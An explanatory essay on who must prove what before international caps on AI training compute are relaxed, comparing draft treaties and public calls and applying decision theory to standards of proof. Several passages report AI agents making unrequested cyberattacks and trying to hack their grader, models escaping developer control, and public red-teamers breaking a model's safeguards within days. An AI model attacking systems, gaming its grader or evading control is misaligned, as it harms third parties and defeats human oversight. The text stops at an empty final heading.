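# Who must prove what before international AI restrictions are lifted

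## What a burden of proof decides when AI restrictions come up for relaxation

A burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. In a criminal trial, a prosecutor who leaves the jury in doubt loses the case, and the accused goes free without having to prove anything. States that agree to restrict a technology need a similar rule if they may one day want to loosen the restriction, because they will probably disagree about the facts then. With advanced artificial intelligence (AI), one government may have test results that it regards as proof of safety while another considers them irrelevant.

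As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on advanced AI development, so the problem is easiest to see in a hypothetical case.

### A cap and a request to raise it

Suppose the United States and China lead an agreement that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and models trained with more of them tend to be more capable. The agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP, a figure taken from a published draft treaty.

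In year six a third state asks the parties to raise the cap tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^25. It submits test results for models that its laboratories have trained up to the present limit. In these tests the models behaved well, and human overseers caught the mistakes they made. Some parties find this convincing, but others reply that good behaviour at 10^24 is weak evidence about a model trained with ten times the computation.

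Whether the cap goes up now depends on rules that the negotiators wrote six years earlier. These rules are separate, though people often call them all the "burden of proof", and changing any one of them can reverse the result.

Suppose the evidence is fixed, and a review panel that has read all of it concludes that there is a 70 percent chance that training at 10^25 is safe enough. Under the agreement as first written, the third state must provide the evidence and persuade the panel that this chance is at least 80 percent, or the cap stays where it is. The panel's estimate is below 80 percent, so the request fails.

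The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side that carries the burden to win. Common-law courts use several. A civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges mostly decline to attach percentages to these phrases, so the 80 percent here is only an illustration. If the negotiators had chosen "more likely than not", the panel's 70 percent would have been enough to raise the cap.

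If the standard returns to 80 percent and the burden of proof moves to the states that object, those states must show an 80 percent chance of danger. They can show only a 30 percent chance, so they lose and the cap rises.

The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence forward, and it may fall on a different side from the burden of proof. A judge can dismiss a claim without weighing it if the claimant has brought too little evidence. In the original agreement, the third state had this duty and met it. But the negotiators could have added a presumption, a conclusion that everyone must take as true until the other side brings enough evidence against it. Suppose a state that files a full set of passed tests gains a presumption that the training is safe. The objectors in year six doubt another party's tests but have run no experiments of their own, so they have no evidence to file. The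 presumption therefore stands and the cap rises, although the panel's estimate is still 70 percent.

Splitting the duties this way can make sense for AI, because the side that has to persuade doesn't always hold the data. The United States and China might have records of larger models they trained before the cap took effect. An agreement could require them to open those records while still requiring the third state to prove its case.

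The AI industry is already discussing a production duty. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, the documents would amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such a duty would stop a developer that has written nothing down, but whether a weak document is good enough depends on the standard of proof.

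The default is what happens to the restriction if nobody proves anything or the parties make no decision. In the original agreement, the cap stays. Suppose instead that it expires at the end of year six unless the parties renew it. If they split over renewal as they did over the test results, the cap expires. The third state wanted a limit of 10^25, so it gets more than it asked for.

Defaults probably matter more between states than in a courtroom, because a judge has to rule but the parties to a treaty can fail to agree. The default can also favor the side that bears the burden of proof. If an agreement requires anyone who wants a higher cap to prove safety, but also contains an expiry date, the cap will lapse on that date even if nobody has met the burden.

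### Two ways to allocate the burden

If the burden is on relaxation, the restriction stays unless those who want it relaxed show that development is safe enough. If the burden is on continuation, those who want to keep the restriction must show that it is still needed, or it lapses. The disputed restriction in the running case is the ban on training runs that use between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

The importance of which side carries the burden depends on the standard of proof it must meet. The table treats "safe enough" and "too dangerous" as the only two possibilities and applies the same standard to either side.

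| Standard of proof | Burden on relaxation: the cap rises if the chance that training is safe enough is | Burden on continuation: the cap rises if that chance is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More likely than not | above 50% | 50% or above |
| 80% | 80% or above | above 20% |
| 95% | 95% or above | above 5% |

Under the civil standard, who bears the burden of proof matters only in an exact tie. Under an 80 percent standard, it matters whenever the chance of safety is between 20 and 80 percent, and under a 95 percent standard, it matters in almost every case. So a state that cares about the outcome has reason to fight over who bears the burden mainly when the standard is high. The panel's 70 percent estimate raises the cap in the first row whoever bears the burden, but in the other two rows the result depends on who bears it.

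The best short argument for placing the burden of proof on those who want to relax restrictions is that the parties may be unable to undo the harm from lifting a cap too early. Somebody may copy a dangerous model and spread it too widely to recall, or the model may escape its developers' control, and restoring the cap would not reverse either. Parties that keep the cap a year too long can still lift it the following year.

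The best reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the restrictions is that the cap itself prevents others from gathering evidence of safety. Nobody can test a 10^25 model while the agreement forbids training one. If strong evidence of safety is required, states may never be able to provide it, and a temporary measure would then become permanent without any government having chosen that.

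The legal maxim that whoever makes a claim must prove it does not help much here, because either side can accurately be described as owing the proof. The third state is making a claim, since it wants to change a rule that everyone accepted. But it can answer that the cap restrains it, and that those who restrain others normally owe a justification, as a police officer does for stopping someone in the street.

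The same finding can also carry very different weight under the two allocations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said on 30 November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Under a burden on relaxation with a high standard, this finding is almost enough to keep the cap in place. It carries much less weight under a burden on continuation, because a lack of proof that a safeguard works is different from evidence that it will fail. States that want to keep the cap would then need more direct evidence, such as records of systems that have escaped human control.

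### The two errors

Parties deciding under uncertainty whether to lift a restriction can err by lifting it while development is still dangerous (wrongful relaxation) or by keeping it after development has become safe enough (needless restriction). No allocation of the burden of proof rules out both errors. Placing the burden on those who want to lift the restriction makes wrongful relaxation rarer and needless restriction more common, while placing it on those who want to keep the restriction does the reverse. Which allocation is better depends on how bad each error would be.

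Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that failing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

Amodei's example of recklessness was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although this extrapolation from a real incident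 is one executive's forecast, it indicates who a wrongful relaxation could harm. An attack on that scale would reach people in states that had voted against raising the cap and in states that had never joined the agreement.

Needless restriction mostly hurts people who would have gained from the technology. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, people will die because of an unnecessary year under the cap, though nobody could say who. Needless restriction also hurts some states more than others. The third state in the running case cannot catch up while the cap lasts. An incumbent, meaning a state or firm whose present position in AI the restriction protects, loses less from waiting and may even gain.

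The parties can't always easily tell whether they are lifting a restriction too early or keeping it too long, because its value depends partly on how people use the time it gives them. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. By the same reasoning, a cap worth keeping in year two can be pointless in year six if the research it made time for has finished or stalled.

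### The state of play in December 2026

The year's public calls began with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks such tools and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for the option to slow down, but not for a cap. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the count later reached 1,386.

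Their employers followed on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training. Only the last of his plan's three steps, coordination with authoritarian governments, would resemble the agreement in the running case. He attached the condition that democratic governments take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

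Governments have moved more slowly. A September summit in Washington between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for an AI dialogue in November, but no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but did not define it. The US had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, though Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge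 of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on four AI guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The announced guardrails include no numerical limit. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

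The same day, Amodei said he now wanted US law to impose a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government have power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford but start-ups cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported both positions on 2 December in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They also found that in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, the laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there had been no new laws and no real enforcement.

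OpenAI's contribution that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closest to a rule for relaxing a limit. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", as quoted by Downes (2026) in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to relax a limit. Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits at all. The objection has some force as long as no standard defines "sufficient", because a developer that may judge its own safeguards can pass any threshold it likes. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories follow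 the rules or what would happen to one that broke them, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

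## How draft AI treaties and public calls allocate the burden

Altman and Brockman left "sufficient safeguards" undefined. Five earlier proposals give more detail on how a limit on AI development could end. If nobody proves anything, four would keep the limit in place, mostly without discussing the burden of proof, and the fifth would let it lapse.

### A prohibition until scientists and the public agree

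The Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute has counted 134,015 signatures.

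This wording requires proof before the prohibition is lifted, but it does not make any particular party responsible for providing it. A laboratory that believes it can build superintelligence safely may publish its evidence, but it then has to wait for researchers across the field to be persuaded. Nobody has to rule on the evidence or reply by a certain date. "Broad" could mean 60 percent of AI researchers or 95 percent, and the signatories did not say whose opinion counts. Even if both conditions are met, the wording permits governments to lift the prohibition but does not oblige them to.

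The signatories require public buy-in as well as proof of safety, and test results cannot supply that buy-in. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, voters might still refuse it because they expected to lose their jobs, and the prohibition would stay. Polls could measure buy-in, and the institute published one with the statement. In it, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the current unregulated development.

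The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This fairly describes the first condition, since a ban that ends on proof of safety is the same rule as a requirement to prove safety first. It doesn't describe the second condition, under which a developer with adequate safety measures could still be refused.

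### A cap that two governments control

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, wrote a full draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A conference version of the paper presents the draft as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice.

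The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the running case, and requires no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. Between the two, a government must report each planned run to a Coalition Technical Body and give its staff access to all the training code and data. The body can refuse a run solely because its staff didn't get enough access. Inspectors from the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing at the training site. The applicant therefore has the burden of production, and the default is refusal, but no article specifies how safe a run must be for the inspectors to approve it.

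The draft also contains two presumptions, one against developers and one in their favor. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorization, the parties must assume it was trying to build superintelligence, and the article provides no way to rebut this. The technical body may exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Exempt projects can get "a presumption of approval" for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or permission to exceed the cap under supervision.

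Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions as a whole, though they call the details open to debate. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they work on, and experts would need to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. There would also need to be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions appears in the treaty articles, so a state that met all of them would have no right under the treaty to a higher cap.

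The articles instead provide a procedure in which an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can make changes only by consensus. The third state in the running case could send its test results to the Council as a recommendation, which the Council would have to consider but could decline to act on. In practice, the standard of proof is whatever persuades both the United States and China, and either can refuse without giving a reason.

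The treaty has no expiry date. The Council must call a review conference every three years and invite all parties, but the conference only assesses whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. If the conference reaches no conclusion, the treaty continues.

A state that withdrew because it wanted a higher cap would end up with less computing power than it had as a member. A state may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During those months it must remove or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). After it leaves, other states may still act against it if they find credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence, with military force as a last resort.

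It is less clear what happens if the technical body itself proposes a higher cap. The commentary on the draft says that relaxing a threshold requires consensus on the Council. But one article lets the body change definitions subject to a Council veto, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft likewise says the body updates FLOP thresholds while Council members hold a veto. Negotiators would have to settle which rule applies, because one government's silence would block a higher cap if consensus is required but let it through if the cap rises unless vetoed.

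A fixed cap may become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for six years, a 10^24 FLOP training run would produce a model as capable as one that took about 7 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began. The draft restricts research on better algorithms to prevent this. If those restrictions fail, even partly, states that want to hold capabilities steady must get the cap lowered, which, like raising it, requires both governments to agree. In an emergency the Director-General can lower the cap at once, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft therefore puts the burden on those who want to relax the original cap, but on those who want to keep an emergency cut in place.

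The paper argues for an open-ended treaty because nobody knows how hard alignment is. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so the parties should prepare for a halt that could last decades. It adds that the treaty would allow a long halt even if leaders later decided a shorter one was acceptable. The possibility of a shorter halt offers some comfort to a state worried about needless restriction, but only if the United States and China both change their minds.

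### An agency that gathers its own evidence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same cap of 10^24 FLOP two years before the MIRI draft. Unlike the MIRI draft, its treaty text includes a relaxation condition, which loosens or ends a restriction once it is met. A new international agency may lift the cap if it acquires "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence.

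"They" seems to mean the agency's own staff. The agency would also research how to control powerful AI, adjust the thresholds and enforce the treaty, so it would produce the evidence, judge it and act on its conclusion. A state or company could presumably send in its own results, but the treaty does not require anyone to submit evidence or require the agency to respond. It also does not explain what makes evidence compelling.

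For training below the cap, Miotti more clearly requires the developer to bring the evidence and prove the case. Anyone who develops or uses a system above 10^21 FLOP must show that they are following appropriate safeguards, such as probabilistic risk assessments and third-party audits.

The only stated ground for lifting the cap is evidence that the agency can build superintelligence safely. That test is much more demanding than the third state's request in the running case warrants, since that state has no plans for superintelligence. The agency can also "adjust" the cap, and the treaty sets no test for that. The parties review the threshold at least once a year, but Miotti expected them to lower it as algorithms improved.

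The treaty commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, so the agency might never exist. If the negotiations fail, no body has clear authority to lift the cap. A separate article bans human-level AI and superintelligence without exception. That ban would remain until the parties changed the treaty, even if the agency found the compelling evidence required and lifted the cap. A state could still leave on six months' notice after stating which extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

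### Limits with no planned end

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for limits without an end date. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the computing speed of models in use at 10^20 FLOP per second. The training cap is a thousand times higher than in the other two drafts, but Aguirre would also impose strict legal liability and licensing on dangerous systems below the cap.

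Aguirre argues that if humanity waits until it can build superintelligence safely, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas rushing could end in catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would come later and that this is a real drawback. "Almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die during the wait, and Amodei's example of his father suggests there could be many of them. The argument is therefore strongest if the wait is short or the danger is very large.

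The caps have no end date, but Aguirre describes how states could raise them. Systems above the caps remain prohibited until states reach an international agreement to lift the caps. An international agency, working with the signatory states, could raise the limit if this seemed safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". This is the highest standard in any of the five proposals. Aguirre defines a "guarantee" as a number for the probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe the number. A review panel could apply that definition, but Aguirre doesn't say what the number should be.

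For systems below the caps, Aguirre explicitly puts the burden on developers. Courts would treat a highly autonomous, general and capable system as abnormally dangerous, and its developer would be liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of fault. A developer could avoid this liability by getting an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case. A developer without a safety case could still train the system if the national authority had approved its safety and security plan, but would bear the full cost of any harm.

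One of Aguirre's conditions for relaxing restrictions depends on whether other countries cooperate. The plan begins with a pause by the United States, which would tell other countries hosting AI development that it might lift the pause if they refused to take similar steps. This first pause could therefore end without anyone having shown that development is safe.

### A limit that lapses unless states agree to keep it

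*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is mainly about the conditions for relaxing restrictions. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft, and that some weaker AI developers remain outside it. The signatories raise the cap in steps as they meet the conditions. None of them can switch off another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

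Finke first looked for precedents in nine agreements on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty once its parties had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before then.

Some of these treaties put the burden on states that wanted the limits to continue. Those states needed the others to agree, but no state had to present evidence. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had a term of 15 years, which the parties could agree to extend by five. Its successor, New START, ran for ten years, was extended once for five, and has now expired. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, any party could end the agreement for everyone after a minimum term of about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. The survey is small and covers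 only the ending of whole treaties, so it may leave out tests that states wrote for loosening a single limit.

Finke proposes four qualities that a good relaxation condition should have. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the parties have dealt with the risks, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or others try to keep the limit in place. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when someone has met it and trusts the evidence. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, because the state may otherwise break the agreement. It has precedent if a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

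Finke ranks them in that order, except that sovereignty comes before verifiability. The ranking assumes that the signatories expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. States that feared AI less would probably care more about keeping a way out. The grades below are Finke's judgments.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
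| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A specification that the parties agree later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

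Even a treaty that sets no condition for lifting its restrictions can end under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. All the parties can consent to end it, or one of them can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, though the requirements for that are strict. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members. Finke cites Aguirre as someone who would never allow certain capabilities, but Aguirre's 2025 text leaves humanity the option of going further with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue.

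Preparedness, the only condition graded high for accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. The signatories might ask a council of experts whether progress is sufficient. But if the council had to estimate, for example, the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, governments that weighed the risks differently might reject its answer. The signatories could instead ask the council to judge progress on a list of specific technical problems, or require a model to pass a test.

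Finke's example shows how easily a test-based condition could fail. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and no one succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty's cap had been raised after the first result, the relaxation would have been wrongful, even though the applicant had met the condition honestly.

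Counting incidents is easier, but having few incidents under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one. Someone who wants to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. A global project would let its members decide together how fast to go, but any state whose participation was required could keep the restrictions from being relaxed by refusing to join.

Finke recommends postponing the preparedness condition because nobody can yet write a good one. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would establish an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could agree to extend the limit for two more years or terminate it. Finke takes the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone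 layer, whose members committed to research and wrote binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The AI agreement would instead impose its restrictions at the start and set the conditions for loosening them later.

Finke's draft treaty would let any state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no such outsider.

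This design puts the burden on states that want to keep the limit, although Finke doesn't describe it in those terms. The limit ends after five years by default. A state that wants to keep it must get the others to accept relaxation conditions or an extension, but a state that wants it to end can refuse both. In the running case, the cap could have expired a year before the third state asked to raise it. If the parties accept relaxation conditions in time, the burden shifts, and the cap presumably stays until someone shows that the conditions are met.

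Finke requires the parties to agree on the conditions so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict. The expiry date makes that balance less likely. If talks fail, a government that wants weak conditions gets no limit, which it may prefer, so it has little reason to compromise. Cautious governments would have to accept weaker conditions or lose the cap. The fallback is also a fixed time limit, which Finke rates low on accuracy, the quality ranked first in the same assessment. The best defense of the design is probably that more states would sign it, since a government that fears an endless cap might accept one for five years, and a temporary cap may be better than a treaty that nobody joins.

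### The proposals compared

The table covers the conditions for lifting or raising the main limit, and leaves out the rules for training below it.

| Proposal | What someone must show | Who decides | Standard | If nobody shows anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development will be safe and controllable, and the public accepts it | Scientists and the public | "Broad" consensus and "strong" buy-in | The prohibition stays |
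| Scher and colleagues | Nothing specific in the articles; the paper suggests progress on alignment, misuse controls and a monitored global project | The United States and China | None stated | The cap stays |
| Miotti | The agency can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence | The same agency | "Compelling evidence" | The cap stays |
| Aguirre | A higher cap is safe and advisable | An international agency, with the signatories | About the level of provable guarantees | The caps stay |
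| Finke | Nothing about safety at first; supporters of the limit must win agreement on conditions or an extension | The signatories, or a subset that they choose | Agreement among those states | The limit lapses after five years |

None of the five texts specifies how high the probability of safety must be. A panel that put it at 70 percent, as in the running case, could not use any of them to decide whether the third state had won.

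The draft treaties and public calls also say little about who must produce the evidence for a higher cap. The two draft treaties require developers or governments to hand over information about training below the cap, but neither requires a state that opposes raising it to share what it knows. The United States and China could withhold any records of their older, larger models and then reject a third state's case for a higher cap for lack of evidence. No proposal explains how much of the evidence it needs a state could gather while the cap prevents it from training the models in question.

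Only Finke clearly plans for gradual increases. The conditions in the Statement and in Miotti's treaty concern superintelligence itself, so they give little guidance on a tenfold increase that might fall well short of it. A negotiator could reasonably require weaker proof for a small step than for a large one, but none of the texts specifies how the standard of proof should vary with the size of the step.

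The proposals that keep the limit in place by default set no deadline for answering a request to relax it. A decision-maker can therefore refuse by never replying, which leaves the applicant with no ruling to dispute. Finke sets a deadline but doesn't say what happens if the parties still disagree after the two-year extension.

The proposals devote even less attention to restoring a limit that should not have been relaxed. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General could lower the cap again for thirty days, but keeping it lower would require both governments to agree. Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit if better algorithms made that necessary. Finke's recommendation has no procedure for restoring limits, so states that discovered a danger after the agreement lapsed would have to negotiate a new agreement.

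## How strong the evidence should be: weighing the two errors

None of the five proposals sets a number for how safe development must be before states relax a limit. Decision theory offers a way to derive one from how bad each of the two errors would be.

Let q be the probability that development above the cap is unsafe. Let L be the loss if the parties raise the cap and development is unsafe, and B the benefit that people miss if the parties keep the cap although development is safe. For now, treat the decision as final: the cap rises today or stays for good. Raising it brings an expected loss of qL, and keeping it brings an expected loss of (1 − q)B. The parties should therefore raise the cap only if

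qL < (1 − q)B, which is the same as q < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, q*. If wrongly relaxing restrictions is 99 times as bad as keeping them needlessly, then B = 1, L = 99 and q* is 1 percent, so the parties would need to be 99 percent sure that development is safe.

Every standard of proof implies how much worse it is to relax a restriction wrongly than to keep one needlessly. "More likely than not" is the right standard if the two errors are equally bad, 80 percent if wrongful relaxation is four times as bad, and 95 percent if it is 19 times as bad. The review panel in the running case put the chance of safety at 70 percent, which would justify raising the cap only if wrongful relaxation were less than about 2.3 times as bad as needless restriction.

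High stakes alone don't justify a high standard. The legal scholar Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, pointed out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change the balance. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and also cause a catastrophe, B and L are both large, but only their ratio affects the threshold. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should be surer of an applicant who wants to carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence, because a mistake would do more harm relative to the benefit.

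### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the parties accept the 1 percent threshold and start with a 10 percent prior probability of danger. The third state's system then passes a test that 95 percent of safe systems pass.

Of 1,000 such systems, 900 would be safe, and 855 of those would pass. If the test wrongly passes 5 percent of the 100 unsafe ones, 5 of the 860 systems that pass are unsafe. A system that has passed then has about a 0.6 percent chance of being unsafe, and the cap should rise. If the test wrongly passes 20 percent of the unsafe ones, 20 of the 875 that pass are unsafe. The chance is then about 2.3 percent, and the cap should stay where it is.

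The dividing line is a wrongful pass rate of about 8.6 percent. How often the test passes safe systems matters much less. If the stricter test passed only 80 percent of them, a pass would still lower the chance of danger to 0.7 percent.

The weaker test alone doesn't help these parties decide, since they would keep the cap whether the system passed or failed. Two passes could be enough for them to lift it. If the test's mistakes were independent, only 4 of the 100 unsafe systems would pass twice, and the danger would fall to about 0.5 percent. But if the test would miss the same flaws both times, the second pass would add nothing.

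The result also depends heavily on the prior.

| Danger before the test | After a pass, if 5% of unsafe systems pass | After a pass, if 20% of unsafe systems pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 8.3% |

Lawyers are often uneasy about using prior probabilities, and Kaplow thinks this unease does harm when a tribunal is deciding what to permit in the future. Similarly, a doctor who read a test result without considering how common the disease was would treat the wrong patients.

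### What is left for the burden of proof

If everyone agreed on q, L and B, it would hardly matter who had the burden of proof. Requiring applicants to show a 99 percent chance of safety has the same effect as requiring objectors to show more than a 1 percent chance of danger, except in an exact tie. Kaplow therefore treats the default as immaterial in such cases. But the outcome changes if negotiators shift the burden to objectors and keep the 99 percent figure, so that objectors must show a 99 percent chance of danger. Negotiators could adopt this very different judgment about the two errors by accident.

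In practice the parties will disagree about q. Suppose one state starts at 2 percent and another at 30 percent. If both see the same system pass the stricter test and update correctly, the first ends at 0.1 percent and the second at 2.2 percent. The first should then vote to raise the cap and the second to keep it. Since they already agree about the test, arguing about it further won't settle the dispute, and the outcome depends on which of them bears the burden of proof.

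They may also disagree about L and B. An incumbent that profits from the cap has less to lose from needless restriction, so its own threshold is lower. Finke raised the problem that governments may reject an expert council's answer. Negotiators could make this less likely by writing the threshold into the agreement and asking the council only for q. Governments would then argue only about facts at each review, having already argued about values when they negotiated the threshold.

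The burden of proof also matters when evidence is missing. If nobody tests anything, the estimated probability of danger stays at the prior. If the prior is 10 percent and the agreed threshold is 1 percent, the cap stays. But the panel may also learn something from a party's silence, depending on which party had the duty to speak.

### Who should have to bring the evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argued that courts can keep the cost of a dispute down through their choice of which side bears the burden of production, the duty to present evidence. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and it is good enough to settle the question. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it supports that side's case, and the other side never does. The court should therefore multiply each side's cost of presenting evidence by the probability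 that this side is right, and give the burden to the side with the smaller product.

For the cap, a 10 percent chance of danger means the objectors would have evidence to present only one time in ten, and the applicant nine times in ten. Giving the objectors the duty to present evidence is therefore cheaper, unless doing so costs them more than nine times what it costs the applicant.

An applicant probably has better access than a foreign government to evidence about its own models. The developer has the model and the training logs, which the government may be unable to get at any price. Hay and Spier use access to explain why an American taxpayer must produce the evidence in tax court, although the tax authority brings the claim. A right to search the other side's files is a poor substitute, because someone who doesn't know which files matter has to read them all. By the same reasoning,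 the United States and China should have to produce the records of older, larger models.

Hay and Spier also compared this arrangement with one in which the court investigates for itself, much as the agency in Miotti's treaty would. An investigator pays for evidence whichever side it favors, while a party pays only for evidence that helps its own case. Relying on the parties for evidence is therefore cheaper unless the investigator can get it for much less.

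These savings are tiny compared with the loss from a wrongful relaxation, so they shouldn't determine how sure the panel must be. Hay and Spier call the choice of who presents evidence "logically independent" of the required level of confidence. In their example, both sides have a perfectly reliable recording of an event, and everyone expects the defendant to lose if nobody plays it. If nobody does, the court can conclude that the recording would have hurt the defendant, whether the required confidence is 1 percent or 99 percent.

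A review panel could reason in the same way. If the United States opposed a higher cap, had a duty to produce its records of an old 10^25 training run, and withheld them, the panel could suspect that the run had gone well. The inference is weaker if the United States had another reason for secrecy, such as protecting its algorithms. If nobody has ever trained a model of that size, there are no records to withhold, and the panel can infer nothing from their absence.

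### How the standard affects behavior before the review

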